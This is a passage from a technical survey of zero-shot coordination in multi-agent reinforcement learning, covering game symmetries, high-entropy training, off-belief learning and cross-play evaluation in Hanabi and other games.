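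Treutlein and colleagues apply this to a game with ten identical levers, two rounds, and rewards of 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. A random choice matches one time in ten, so the average reward is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 per round. If the levers' names stay fixed for the episode, agents that match in the first round can repeat their lever in the second and earn 1. Agents that don't match do best by choosing at random between the two levers already pulled, which earns 0 on average.

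| When the levers can change names | What the agents can do in round two | Best average return |
|---|---|---|
| Never (self-play) | Pull a lever they settled on in training | 2, with the training partner only |
| Once, before the episode | Repeat a lever that worked | −0.8 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.7 |
| Before each round | Choose at random again | −0.8 − 0.8 = −1.6 |

If the levers change names before each round, the agents cannot identify the lever they just pulled, so they cannot build on an early success. Treutlein and colleagues point out that these agents could never learn to communicate either, because a message could not keep its meaning from one round to the next.

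With two levers, this notion removes the tie between "repeat" and "switch" by making both impossible, so the agents choose at random twice and earn 0. Ordinary other-play also averages 0 across runs if half of the runs produce each policy. To do better, the agents must remember what worked and agree on how to respond, and neither notion of symmetry lets them do both.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, show how much memory helps when a game lasts more rounds. Two players each name a colour, and each earns 12 points if they match on yellow, blue or green, 10 if they match on red, and nothing if they differ. In a single round, players who cannot tell the three better colours apart should both choose red, since guessing among the three earns 4 on average.

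In repeated play, the players can reach a long-run average of 12 points per round. They first choose at random among the three better colours and keep any colour on which they match. After a mismatch, each player keeps its own colour or switches to the partner's, with equal probability, until they match. The method from the three-lever game is faster. After a first mismatch, both players can choose the one better colour that neither has used. With this method, they fall short of 12 by an average of 8 points in the first round and by nothing later, while with red they fall short by 2 points in every round. The faster method therefore scores higher on average than red if the game lasts at least five rounds.

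In 1990, long before researchers trained agents for it, the economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller studied repeated coordination without a common language. Players may also have some other basis for telling the colours apart, and here Tewolde and colleagues refer to Schelling's focal points and to work by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Christoph Kuzmics (2013) on hidden symmetries.

Exact symmetry can also be too narrow a notion. Suppose the three better colours are worth 11.9, 12 and 12.1. No two are interchangeable, so under a strict reading of the rules both players should choose the colour worth 12.1. But if each player is slightly unsure of the payoffs, they may disagree about which colour that is. Tewolde and colleagues cite an argument that even slight uncertainty may be reason enough for both to choose red. They leave a general theory of approximate symmetry to future research.

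Game theorists have also defined symmetry between players in several ways. *Structural Relations of Symmetry among Players in Strategic Games* (Tohmé and Viglizzo, 2019) shows that with three or more players, one of these definitions holds only if all players receive the same payoff in every outcome. Cooperative games with a shared reward meet that condition.

### The cost of finding symmetries

Whichever notion designers prefer, they must find the symmetries before using them. Tewolde and colleagues study this problem for games written as a complete table of payoffs. They prove that deciding whether a game has any symmetry besides the identity is as hard as deciding whether a graph has one. Counting all of a game's symmetries, or finding a small set that generates the rest, is as hard as graph isomorphism.

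The proof turns any network into a game. Two players each pick a point, and the payoff depends only on whether their points are the same, linked or unlinked. A renaming of the actions then preserves the payoffs exactly when it preserves the links, so anyone who could find the game's symmetries could also find the network's. The result holds even for two-player games with a shared reward.

When Tewolde and colleagues wrote in 2025, no known method solved graph isomorphism in time polynomial in the size of the graph, although the best one came fairly close. But if the number of actions per player stays below a fixed limit, a program can find all the symmetries in polynomial time. Polynomial time is also enough if it looks only for symmetries that exchange players without renumbering their actions.

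These easy cases help little with a game like Hanabi. Writing such a Dec-POMDP as a payoff table would require a separate action for every deterministic policy, making the table far too large to store. People can read Hanabi's colour permutations off the rules, but a designer who wants one algorithm for many unknown games cannot rely on finding symmetries this way.

A game can be hard to solve even when the players know its symmetries. In a table with a shared reward, the best outcome is easy to find because it is the largest entry. But if the players must respect a given set of symmetries, even finding an equilibrium is in general as hard as a broad class of problems that people solve with gradient descent. The exception is a game with so many symmetries that few distinct options remain. The colour game, for example, reduces to choosing the probability r of naming red that maximises 10r²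 + 4(1 − r)².

### Symmetry from randomness in training

Forkel and colleagues obtained symmetric policies without looking for symmetries. They used ordinary self-play with an unusually large bonus for entropy, the randomness in an agent's choices. After training, each agent always takes the most likely action under its policy, a step they call greedification.

They prove that every Dec-POMDP has a threshold for the strength of this bonus. Above it, training leads to the same joint policy from every starting point, and all the game's symmetries leave this policy unchanged. The bonus pulls each choice towards equal probabilities, and when the pull is strong enough, there is only one joint policy where training can settle. Relabelling that policy by a symmetry of the game gives a policy where training can also settle. Since there is only one, the relabelling must leave it unchanged.

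The theorem covers an idealised form of training, in which the program stores separate parameters for every history and follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. An earlier version of the paper also covered training with noisy gradient estimates and steps of ordinary size, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof. They withdrew the result, though they still expect it to be true.

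The bonus must also reward randomness only in the current choice. A common alternative also rewards an action for the randomness it makes possible later. Forkel and colleagues describe a game in which matching on either of two actions leads to an extra round with ten meaningless options. The alternative bonus rewards the agents for settling on one of those two actions, because the extra round gives them more chances to be random. A larger bonus makes the problem worse.

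The simple version worked very well in Hanabi. The two-player agents described earlier were trained this way. They scored 24.45 in cross-play and beat those with learned relabellings. With three players, raising the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.05 lifted the cross-play score from 3.57 to 24.28. With four players, the same change lifted it from 0.31 to 24.10. With five players, a coefficient of 0.08 lifted it from 0.32 to 21.27, and a different network design reached 23.59.

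Designers do not have to agree on the exact entropy coefficient. Agents trained with different values cooperated almost perfectly if both values were high and close together. But other settings can reduce cooperation, including the one that controls how far training relies on predictions of future reward instead of the rewards that actually follow. With the entropy coefficient at 0.05, two-player cross-play was 24.48 with this setting at 0.9, 16.18 at 0.8 and 7.94 at 0.5, while self-play stayed above 24.4 throughout. Each setting had only four runs and the lower two averages are very uncertain, but designers clearly need to agree on more than using high entropy.

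High entropy also has a weakness that no choice of settings removes. An agent above the threshold learns to play with a partner that is often random, much as it would if Φ contained every mapping of policies. Forkel and colleagues give a game with three actions in which two players earn 3 for matching on either of the first two, 2 for matching on the third, and nothing otherwise. The best symmetric policy is the third action, which earns 2 every time. With a nearly random partner, the first two actions score higher on average because a match on either earns more. The trained agents therefore choose between those two and earn 1.5 on average.

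By the same reasoning, the method fails in the original lever game. With a nearly random partner, a 1.0 lever is worth slightly more than the 0.9 lever, so the agents end up guessing among the nine 1.0 levers.

The signalling game with a cat and a dog shows the same weakness. When Alice loses 3 points for showing Bob the animal, high entropy leads to the best symmetric policy, which earns 7. If she loses 8 points instead, that policy still earns 2, more than the 1 point for ending the game at once. But Alice learns to end the game, because the Bob she trains with guesses wrong too often to make showing the animal worthwhile. With less entropy, Bob guesses reliably, but the agents invent a private code again.

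### When no symmetry is left to exploit

In the game where two players must pick the same one of five cards, better relabellings cannot help, because the cards differ only in position and colour. Benintendi and colleagues (October 2026) studied a version with seven deliberation steps, in which each agent points at cards without seeing where its partner points, followed by a final, private choice. Other-play stayed at chance, one match in five, even in self-play. High entropy coefficients, up to 100,000, never raised cross-play above chance.

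MATE adds a signal to other-play, based on joint attention, the human habit of following another person's gaze to a shared object. Each agent's network has an attention map, which shows how strongly the network is using each part of the image. At every step, the agent receives its partner's map from the previous step, translated into the agent's own labels. Training also rewards the agent for attending to objects its partner will soon attend to. The agents start by attending to different cards, gradually converge on one, and then pick it.

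MATE agents matched in 87.2% of games in self-play and 82.3% in cross-play. Each part of the method was necessary. Without other-play, the agents were perfect in self-play but at chance in cross-play. Removing either the partner's map or the reward for attending to the same objects also left them at chance.

The comparison with other-play is uneven, since MATE agents can see something of their partner and other-play agents cannot. Without labels or any view of the partner, no method can do better than chance in this game. The experiment does show that a channel between agents that have not trained together is not enough on its own, since agents that received the maps but were not trained to focus on shared objects could not use them.

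In a second test, two agents had to collect apples that neither could pick up alone. MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for ordinary self-play training. In a layout of Overcooked V2 where only one agent knows the recipe, MATE averaged 132.2 in cross-play, compared with 125.3 for high entropy and 116.8 for other-play. The margin over high entropy is well within measurement error. The agents' fields of view overlapped for only about two-thirds of each game, which limited how much attention could help.

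The other-play score in that kitchen is higher than the 47 that earlier researchers reported for the same layout. Benintendi and colleagues attribute the improvement to a change in what the agents see. The original program placed each agent's view inside a fixed map of the kitchen, and agents built conventions around positions on that map, which relabelling the ingredients did not change. Centring the view on the agent removed those positions, while the list of symmetries stayed the same.

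In return, MATE adds a requirement that both agents expose their attention in a form the other can read. Training also requires a detector that picks out the relevant objects. Agents from independent runs of one program meet these conditions automatically. A person or another firm's robot might not, and Benintendi and colleagues did not test either.

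## Off-belief learning: partners who share a starting point for reading actions

Other-play and the methods based on it prepare an agent for partners with different labels. Off-belief learning (OBL), which Hu and colleagues proposed in 2021, instead limits what an agent may conclude from its partner's moves. The agent plans for a competent partner but interprets that partner's past moves as if a simpler policy had chosen them, such as one that moves at random. Designers who start from the same simple policy should arrive at the same agent, without a list of symmetries or a tie-breaking function.

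### One policy for the past and another for the future

The method applies to turn-based games that end after a limited number of moves. An agent about to move knows its own history τ but not the hidden facts, such as the cards in its own hand in Hanabi. Let z be a complete record of the game so far, including the hidden facts. Many records can fit the same history, and their probabilities depend on how the partner chooses its moves. For example, a colour hint reveals more from a partner that hints only about playable cards than from one that hints at random.

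Off-belief learning takes these probabilities from a fixed base policy, π₀, and computes a new policy, π₁, in three steps:

1. Find the probability of each record z, as if every agent had followed π₀ up to now:

   B₀(z | τ) = P(z | τ, π₀)

2. Find the value of each action *a*, assuming that every agent will follow π₁ from now on:

   Q(τ, a) = Σ_z B₀(z | τ) · [R(s, a) + E V₁(z′)]

3. Choose actions with probabilities that rise with their value:

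   π₁(a | τ) = exp(Q(τ, a)/T) / Σ_b exp(Q(τ, b)/T)

Here *s* is the current state in the record z, and z′ is the record after the action. V₁(z′) is the total reward the team can still expect from z′ if everyone follows π₁. The rule in step 3 is called a softmax, and T now stands for its temperature, not for the horizon. The lower T is, the more reliably the agent takes the best action.

In a real game the partner follows π₁, not π₀, so the beliefs in step 1 are deliberately wrong about the past. The plan in step 2 allows for this, so an agent considering a hint expects its partner to make good use of the hint's literal content and read nothing else into it.

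### Why separate runs agree

In self-play, what a hint means depends on when players give it, and when a hint is useful depends on how the partner interprets it. This circular problem has many stable solutions, and training settles on one of them by chance. Off-belief learning avoids the circularity by taking the beliefs from π₀, which the designers fix before training starts.

Hu and colleagues prove that for any T above 0, each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, the value of an action depends only on the rewards and on B₀, so the softmax gives one set of probabilities. At the move before, the value also depends on how π₁ will make the last move, which is already determined. The same argument applies to each earlier move. Two designers who do this calculation separately get the same policy, so their agents score as well together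 as each does in self-play.

The temperature has to be above 0 because of ties. An agent that always took the best action would need some way to choose between two equally good ones, and another designer's agent might choose differently. The softmax gives both actions the same probability.

Uniqueness also prevents the policy from breaking the game's symmetries, as it does in high-entropy training. If π₀ is uniformly random, every symmetry of the game leaves π₁ unchanged.

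A second theorem compares the returns of the two policies:

J(π₁) ≥ J(π₀) − t_max · T/e

where t_max is the largest possible number of moves and e ≈ 2.718. To see why, imagine a team that follows π₀ throughout, then one that switches to π₁ for the last move only, then for the last two moves, and so on back to the start. Each time, the agent at the new switching point is right about both the past and the future. The switch can therefore cost the team only what the softmax loses by sometimes taking inferior actions.

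The published constant, 1/e ≈ 0.37, is too small when an agent has three or more actions. For example, if the actions have values 0, −1.5 and −1.5 and T is 1, the softmax loses about 0.46 on average. The bound holds if ln k replaces 1/e, where k is the number of actions, because the loss per move is never more than T ln k. The loss still vanishes as T approaches 0.

Designers can apply the procedure again with π₁ as the new base policy. If a round leaves the policy unchanged, the agents' beliefs about the past have become accurate. Hu and colleagues show that no agent can then gain much at any point in the game by changing its behaviour alone, though the two agents might still do much better by changing together.

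### Grounded policies

The most natural base policy is one that ignores private information. Bayes' rule weighs each possible hidden fact by how likely the partner's move would be if that fact were true. If the partner moves at random, its move is equally likely whatever the facts are, so this factor cancels. What remains is the grounded belief:

B_G(z | τ) = P(z) Π_t P(o_t | z) / Σ_z′ P(z′) Π_t P(o_t | z′)

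Here P(z) is the probability of the record before the agent has seen anything, o_t is what the agent observed at step t, and the denominator sums over every record z′ that might be true. No term in the formula represents the partner's reasons for acting.

Hu and colleagues prove that, as T approaches 0, any π₀ that depends only on public information leads to an optimal grounded policy, meaning the best policy that uses only what the environment reveals. Players following it can still communicate. One may give a hint because its literal content will help the partner, even if giving it puts the team at some disadvantage.

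Hanabi does not quite meet the condition. Every hint must point to at least one card, so the number of legal hints depends on the partner's hand. A player that picks uniformly among its legal moves therefore reveals a little about that hand with every move. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) simulated such partners in *The Convention Gap* and found that this leak had a very small effect, with cards failing 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points less often than the literal content of the hints implied.

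### The cat and the dog

The signalling game with a cat and a dog comes from the off-belief learning paper. In this original version, Alice signals with a light, and she loses 5 points instead of 3 if she removes a barrier to show Bob the animal. Bob can also earn 0.5 points by declining to guess. As before, a correct guess earns 10 points, a wrong guess loses 10, and Alice can end the game to earn 1.

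Suppose π₀ is uniformly random. A random Alice would use the light equally often for cats and dogs, so a light signal leaves Bob at 50/50. Guessing is then worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 10 = 0, and he opts out. Alice can work this out, and compares her options:

| Alice's move | Bob's reply under π₁ | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Light on or off | Opts out | 0.5 |
| End the game | None | 1 |
| Remove the barrier | Names the animal he sees | 10 − 5 = 5 |

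She removes the barrier. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, ten agents trained with off-belief learning scored 5 both with themselves and with one another. Ten self-play agents used the light as a code instead, and about half of their pairings scored 10 while the rest scored −10.

A best response to a random partner gives a third answer, which is for Alice to end the game and take 1 point. If Bob picks among his three options at random, he earns (10 − 10 + 0.5)/3 ≈ 0.17 on average whether or not he can see the animal, so removing the barrier would lose almost 5 points. This best response is the first level of a cognitive hierarchy, a model from behavioural economics in which each level responds to players at lower levels. Assuming a random partner is a reasonable way to interpret past moves without conventions, but it also leads a player to expect no useful cooperation in future moves.

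In the experiment, agents at higher levels of the cognitive hierarchy went straight from ending the game to using incompatible light codes. An Alice who played an exact best response to a level 1 Bob would instead remove the barrier, because that Bob names the right animal whenever he sees it.

### Adding levels of interpretation

A grounded policy uses none of the information that a partner's choices could reveal. Designers can recover some of this information by building a sequence of policies. Off-belief learning computes level 1 with random play as the base policy, then level 2 with level 1 as the base policy, and so on.

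An agent at level 2 assumes that its partner's past moves came from a sensible grounded player. If the partner passes up a move that looks useful, the agent infers that the partner probably knows a reason against it. In Hanabi, a level 1 agent may name a card's colour first or its rank first, depending on which is more likely to leave its partner with a playable card. Level 2 agents learn this pattern and treat the type of hint as information. Later levels reinforce such habits until they become conventions. Unlike conventions from self-play, these can all be traced to how a grounded player behaves.

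An off-belief agent at level 3 expects its partner to play at level 3 from now on, whereas a level-3 agent in a cognitive hierarchy expects its partner to play at a lower level. In a turn-based game with nothing hidden, off-belief learning finds the best policy at level 1, but a cognitive hierarchy may need as many levels as the game has moves to find it.

More levels do not always add conventions. In the cat and dog game, the light is worth 0.5 to a level 1 Alice whichever animal she sees, so she uses it equally often for both, and a level 2 Bob learns nothing from it. With exact arithmetic, Alice therefore removes the barrier at every level. Hu and colleagues' program still gave different results from run to run at higher levels. They attribute this to situations that rarely occur, where small errors at one level grow at the next, and suggest a higher temperature as one remedy.

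### Training with imagined hands

Computing exact beliefs for every history is impossible in a game as large as Hanabi. A simple alternative would be to play with π₀ up to some point and train π₁ only from there. But random play almost never reaches the positions that good players reach, so this would waste most of the training. Hu and colleagues instead train a neural network, the belief model, to guess the hidden cards:

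1. Play many games with π₀ and record each player's history and true hand.
2. Train the belief model to predict the hand from the history, one card at a time from oldest to newest.
3. Start training π₁ in ordinary games. At each turn, use the belief model to draw an imagined hand that the player might hold if π₀ had produced the past.
4. Apply the player's chosen action to both the real game and the imagined one.
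5. In the imagined game only, let the partner reply with the current version of π₁, and use the result to update the value of the player's action.
6. Continue the real game and repeat.

Hu and colleagues call the moves in the imagined game fictitious transitions. The value that the network learns to predict is

r′_t + r′_{t+1} + max_a Q(τ′_{t+2}, a)

where the primes mark the imagined game. The first two terms are the rewards for the player's action and the partner's reply. The last is the estimated value of the player's best action on its next turn.

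The imagined hand prevents private codes. Suppose Alice starts to hint at red whenever Bob's first card is playable. In the real game, Bob would benefit from playing that card. But when the program evaluates his play, it draws a hand that fits the literal content of the hints, as if a random player had given them. The first card in that hand is no more likely than usual to be playable, so Bob has no incentive to learn the code. Giving the agents grounded beliefs as an extra input would not prevent such codes, since the agents could still develop conventions around those beliefs.

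The practical method takes the best action where the theorem uses a softmax, so separate runs may break ties differently.

### The Hanabi results of 2021

Hu and colleagues trained five agents per method for two-player Hanabi. They also tested them with three unfamiliar partners: a bot that relies on rank hints, one that relies on colour hints, and one that imitates people. They trained the imitator, Clone Bot, on 240,954 human games from an online platform. The table gives average scores:

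| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank bot | Colour bot | Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| K-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| OBL level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| OBL level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| OBL level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
| OBL level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

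The level 1 result shows how far a team can get in Hanabi with almost no conventions. The level 1 agents knew both the colour and rank of more than 60% of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of about another 28%, but this was often enough, for example when every colour still needed a 1. They sometimes gambled on unknown cards late in the game, but stopped when the team had one life left.

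Separate runs agreed closely at every level, as the theory predicts. In cross-play, level 4 beat other-play by about 2 points. It also scored almost twice as much as other-play when paired with Clone Bot. With three players, level 4 scored 23.02 in cross-play and other-play scored 17.36.

Other-play did much better with the rank bot, but this comparison favours other-play because it usually settles on rank hints in Hanabi, and the rank bot was one of the five other-play agents. From level 2 to level 4, the off-belief agents' scores rose with the colour bot and fell with the rank bot.

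Clone Bot scored about 21 points when paired with a copy of itself, over 4 points more than when paired with the best off-belief agent. Hu and colleagues expected off-belief agents to do better than other-play agents with real people too, but the experiment included no human players.

These cross-play scores are no longer the best. Forkel and colleagues rebuilt off-belief learning with a newer training algorithm and reached 24.30 at level 6, slightly below the 24.45 of their high-entropy agents. Each training run through level 6 took more than 240 hours, compared with more than 40 for a high-entropy agent.

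### What the partner must share

Off-belief learning requires partners to agree on how to read actions instead of on symmetries. For this agreement to be exact, the partner's designer must use the same base policy, number of levels, temperature and, where agents act simultaneously, order of moves.

Designers can often agree easily on the base policy, π₀. When all actions are public, every π₀ that ignores private information produces the same grounded beliefs, so designers don't have to choose the same one. In a cognitive hierarchy, however, the choice of starting policy can change the result.

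The number of levels matters more. Fukushima and Puphal paired agents from different levels, using Hu and colleagues' released models, which include a fifth level. Two level 1 agents averaged 21.09 points. A level 1 agent averaged 21.37 with a level 2 partner but only 19.33 with a level 5 partner. The level 5 agent took level 1's colour hints as signals to play the card. When it acted on such a hint at once, the card failed 13.3% of the time, compared with about 1% when both agents were at level 5. Levels 2 to 5 were much more compatible, with every mixed pair averaging between 22.8 and 23.8.

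From level 2 on, the temperature T determines how much an agent infers from its partner's choices. Suppose a hint is worth 1 point more than a discard when a certain card is playable. With T = 1, a level 1 player in that position hints about 2.7 times as often as it discards, so a discard is only weak evidence that the card is not playable. With T = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000, so a discard is almost conclusive evidence. Level 2 agents that assume different temperatures can therefore draw different conclusions from the same move.

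The order of moves matters because the uniqueness theorem fails when agents act at the same time. In a single simultaneous round there is no past to reinterpret, and the method is identical to self-play. Hu and colleagues' solution is to rewrite the game so that one agent moves before the other, but keeps its move hidden until both have acted. The agent that moves later treats the hidden move as a product of π₀. They note that the chosen order can affect the policy, and a small game shows how:

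| | Bob goes left | Bob goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Alice goes up | 6 | 4 |
| Alice goes down | 0 | 5 |

If Bob moves later, he assumes that Alice has moved at random. He expects 3 from going left and 4.5 from going right, so he goes right. Alice foresees this and goes down, for a return of 5. If Alice moves later, she assumes that Bob has moved at random. She expects 5 from going up and 2.5 from going down, so she goes up. Bob foresees this and goes left, for a return of 6. Each order gives a unique and sensible policy. But if Alice's designer assumes that Bob moves later and Bob's designer assumes that Alice does, Alice goes down, Bob goes left, and they earn nothing.

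### A unique policy that coordinates badly

Designers who agree on everything may still share a poor policy. Suppose that Alice and Bob play the lever game with nine levers that give a reward of 1.0 and one that gives 0.9. Alice pulls first, and Bob pulls without seeing her choice. The base policy pulls all ten levers equally often.

Bob believes that Alice has pulled each lever with probability 0.1. A 1.0 lever is then worth 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1 to him, and the 0.9 lever is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. As T approaches 0, he avoids the 0.9 lever and pulls each of the others with probability 1/9. Alice expects this, so each 1.0 lever is worth 1/9 to her and the 0.9 lever is worth nothing. She therefore also pulls each 1.0 lever with probability 1/9. Their expected return is 1/9, although they could get 0.9 by both pulling the 0.9 lever, as other-play agents do.

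Adding more levels does not change the policy. At level 2, Bob believes that Alice has pulled one of the nine 1.0 levers, so the 0.9 lever is now worth nothing to him. Neither agent can gain by switching alone. All the theorems hold, but the agents still fail to match eight times out of nine.

The result depends heavily on π₀. If the base policy pulled the 0.9 lever with probability 0.12 instead of 0.10, and split the rest evenly among the other levers, the 0.9 lever would be worth 0.108 to Bob and each of the others about 0.098. Both agents would then choose the 0.9 lever and earn 0.9. The two base policies lead to different results, even though neither uses private information, because the hidden fact in this game is Alice's own move, and Bob's only source of beliefs about it is π₀. But designers cannot adjust π₀ to suit the game, because they must agree on a method before they know which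 game their agents will play.

Off-belief learning also prevents agents from building a convention during a game. Muglich and colleagues point to the game with three identical levers and two rounds, in which other-play agents earn 4/3 by using what happened in the first round. An off-belief agent treats its partner's next hidden move as random regardless of the first round, so it has no reason to prefer any lever. Both agents choose at random twice and earn 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation, since people often adapt to each other and establish conventions as they play.

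### Belief errors in unfamiliar games

The theory assumes exact beliefs, but the belief model is trained on one kind of game and used in another. For level 1, it is trained on games between random players, whose average score is close to zero. It is then used to predict hands in the games of an agent that scores about 20 points, where the histories are longer and very different. Cui, Hu and colleagues measured this problem and proposed a remedy in *Off-Team Learning* (2022).

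The method takes situations from the new policy's games but interprets moves according to the base policy. At each turn, the program draws an imagined hand from the current belief model and lets the base policy make the next move. The resulting situation and its hidden hand become a training example, and the real game continues with the new policy. Training the belief model directly on the new policy's games would not work, because the model would learn to interpret moves as the new policy's.

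To make the problem easier to see, Cui and colleagues gave the team two lives instead of three and also ran a version without the check that normally rejects impossible hands, such as one with a blue card where a hint has already ruled out blue. With two lives and no check, the ordinary belief model produced a possible hand only about 83% of the time at level 1, and the agents averaged 16.71 in cross-play. With the new method, more than 99.5% of the hands were possible and the average was 21.15. With the check in place, the scores were much closer, at 20.17 for the ordinary model and 21.05 for the new method, so the check had masked much of the problem.

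The agent's own network can also fail in unfamiliar situations, even when its beliefs are good. In standard Hanabi, the cross-play score for ordinary off-belief learning peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 at level 5. When Cui and colleagues also trained the agents and belief models on games with neighbouring levels, the score kept rising and reached 24.30 at level 5.

They tried the same idea with 3,200 games played by a rank-hinting bot or by a clone of human players. The agent's score rose from 14.47 to 15.66 with the rank bot and from 16.19 to 16.64 with the clone, though the gain with the rank bot is not much larger than the measurement error. We would expect small gains, because the agent becomes familiar with the positions its partner creates but still reads the partner's moves through the old base policy, so it does not learn the partner's conventions.

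### Conventions at each level

Two measurements from autumn 2026 show what the levels add in Hanabi. Both use the measure applied earlier to human players, the convention gap: the failure rate that the literal evidence predicts minus the actual one. Fukushima and colleagues computed it over 1,000 self-play games at each level:

| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
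|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

Agents at higher levels play cards that look riskier on the literal evidence, yet fewer of the cards they play fail than at level 1. A tendency to hint at playable cards is enough to produce the small gap at level 1, so the gap does not mean that level-1 agents use a convention.

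In October, Fukushima and Puphal found that about three-quarters of the gap at level 5 comes from plays an agent makes immediately after its partner has named the card's colour. On the literal evidence, 41.1% of these plays should fail, but only 0.8% do. Their share of all plays rises from 18.1% at level 1 to 40.4% at level 5. Roughly, then, a colour hint gradually becomes an instruction to play as the level rises. This fits the 2021 results, in which higher levels did better with the colour bot and worse with the rank bot.

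The convention does not depend on an immediate response. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level 5 agents from playing a card straight after a colour hint, the average score fell by only 2.03 points, because the agents often played the card a turn later. When they stopped the agents from ever playing a card known only by colour, the score fell by 5.77 points.

The human gap of about 26 points is larger than the gap at any level. People responded to fresh colour hints about as successfully as level 5 agents. They differed most on hints that point to one card but mean the partner should play another, a convention that the players' community teaches. When people played a card after a colour hint on a different card, their gap was 61.3 points, compared with 13.7 for level 5, and they made such plays about nine times as often.

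Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the fixed base policy may prevent off-belief agents from learning this convention. Each level can only build on patterns in the play of the level below. A level 1 agent chooses a hint for what it reveals about the cards it touches, so level 2 has little reason to connect the hint with any other card. The human convention works because both players learned it before the game, and off-belief learning was meant to make such prior agreement unnecessary.

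## Testing whether real partners fit the assumption

The theory behind other-play and off-belief learning concerns partners that meet exact conditions. To find out how agents do with partners that exist, researchers have to pair them with some. They use four kinds, which lie at increasing distances from the agent's own training run:

| Partner in the test | What differs from the agent's own training | What a high score supports |
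|---|---|---|
| Another seed of the same program | Chance events | This program produces compatible agents from run to run |
| Another implementation of the same algorithm | Also code, settings or network design | Designers can cooperate without sharing a program |
| An agent from another algorithm | Also the training method | The agent can work with some strangers outside the strict partner class |
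| A person, or a model of one | Almost everything | The agent suits the people tested, or those the model imitates |

Most papers on new methods rely mainly on the first kind.

### Different seeds of one program

In 2020, Hu and colleagues described cross-play between training runs as an easily computed proxy for a method's potential with people. They argued that if agents from separate runs of one method cannot cooperate, they are unlikely to cooperate with agents produced by a different process, let alone with a person. A low score therefore suggests that a method will do poorly with people, but a high score is harder to interpret because two runs of one program share their code, settings and network design, any of which could lead both to the same convention.

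Agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) scored much higher in Hanabi cross-play when they all shared a network design. Hu and colleagues' twelve SAD agents, which had four network designs, averaged 2.52 points. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023), Yu, Qiu and colleagues trained ten SAD agents that differed only in seed, and these averaged 14.12. Other training conditions also differed between the two groups, so network design may not explain the whole gap.

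The number of seeds also matters, because cross-play scores tend to fall into clusters. If a quarter of all training runs end in "swerve right" and the rest in "swerve left", five runs will all end in "left" about 24% of the time, and the gap between self-play and cross-play will appear to be zero. With eight runs, this still happens 10% of the time.

Pairing every run with every other produces scores that are not independent. Eight runs give 28 pairs, and each run appears in seven of them. In one experiment by Wolski and colleagues, three of eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents, and 18 of the 28 pairs would include at least one of those three. Wolski and colleagues therefore calculated the uncertainty of their averages with an estimator from Forkel and colleagues that uses each run in only one pair.

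### Different implementations of one algorithm

Under Treutlein and colleagues' revised definition, designers may share the idea of an algorithm but not its code. Ideally, several teams would build agents from the same description, and testers would pair those agents. That is too expensive to do routinely, so Wolski and colleagues approximated it in August 2026 by varying a program themselves. They call the resulting score cross-implementation cross-play.

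They tested other-play in Yokai, using independent PPO as the base learner, the training algorithm to which other-play is added. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train agents with three types of network and two entropy coefficients, 0.01 and 0.05. Two of the network types, GRU and LSTM, have a memory that carries over from one step to the next. The third, a feedforward network, does not, and it did much worse.
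2. Create further implementations by changing other details. These were the discount factor, the number of hidden layers, the starting weights, the learning-rate schedule, the number of batches per update, two limits on the size of updates, and the setting that controls how far training relies on predicted rewards.
3. Train each of the 22 implementations with eight seeds, which gives 176 policies. A single run took up to nine hours on a graphics processor.
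4. Discard every implementation whose average self-play score was below 5. Eleven remained, all with GRU or LSTM networks.

The table gives the average cross-play scores for the eleven that remained:

| Pairing | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds, same implementation | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

The difference is only 0.04, so Wolski and colleagues conclude that the usual test with different seeds is a reasonable substitute for the more thorough one. But the first interval is wide, so they could have missed a real gap of a few tenths of a point.

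Discarding half of the implementations is less of a problem than it may seem, because designers can measure their own agents' self-play scores and would not release an agent that plays badly even with its training partner. But filtering by self-play score does not catch every setting that makes an agent a poor partner. Forkel and colleagues' high-entropy agents cooperated much worse across runs when training relied more on predicted rewards, although their self-play scores barely changed.

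All 22 implementations also reflect one team's reading of other-play. Independent teams might disagree about which symmetries to include, or whether to exchange the players as well as the labels. They might also present the game to the network differently. This experiment did not vary that choice, which seems to have made a large difference to other-play's score in Overcooked V2. Wolski and colleagues point out that they tested only one game, one base learner and one method of zero-shot coordination. They leave open whether the result holds for Q-learning, which trains agents to predict the value of each action, or for off-belief learning.

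### What "the same algorithm" has to include

Other-play's record in Hanabi is much less uniform. Researchers have combined it with several base learners, with very different results in cross-play:

| Source | Base learner | Agents | Without other-play | With other-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 2020 | SAD, four network designs | 12 | 2.52 | 15.32 |
| Hu and colleagues, 2020 | SAD with auxiliary task, four network designs | 12 | 17.65 | 22.07 |
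| Hu and colleagues, 2021 | Recurrent Q-learning with auxiliary task | 5 | not reported | 21.77 |
| Muglich and colleagues | Independent PPO | 5 | 4.02 | 8.61 |
| Yu and colleagues | Independent Q-learning | 10 | 13.55 | 11.93 |
| Yu and colleagues | Value decomposition network | 10 | 7.70 | 6.11 |
| Yu and colleagues | SAD | 10 | 14.12 | 11.35 |

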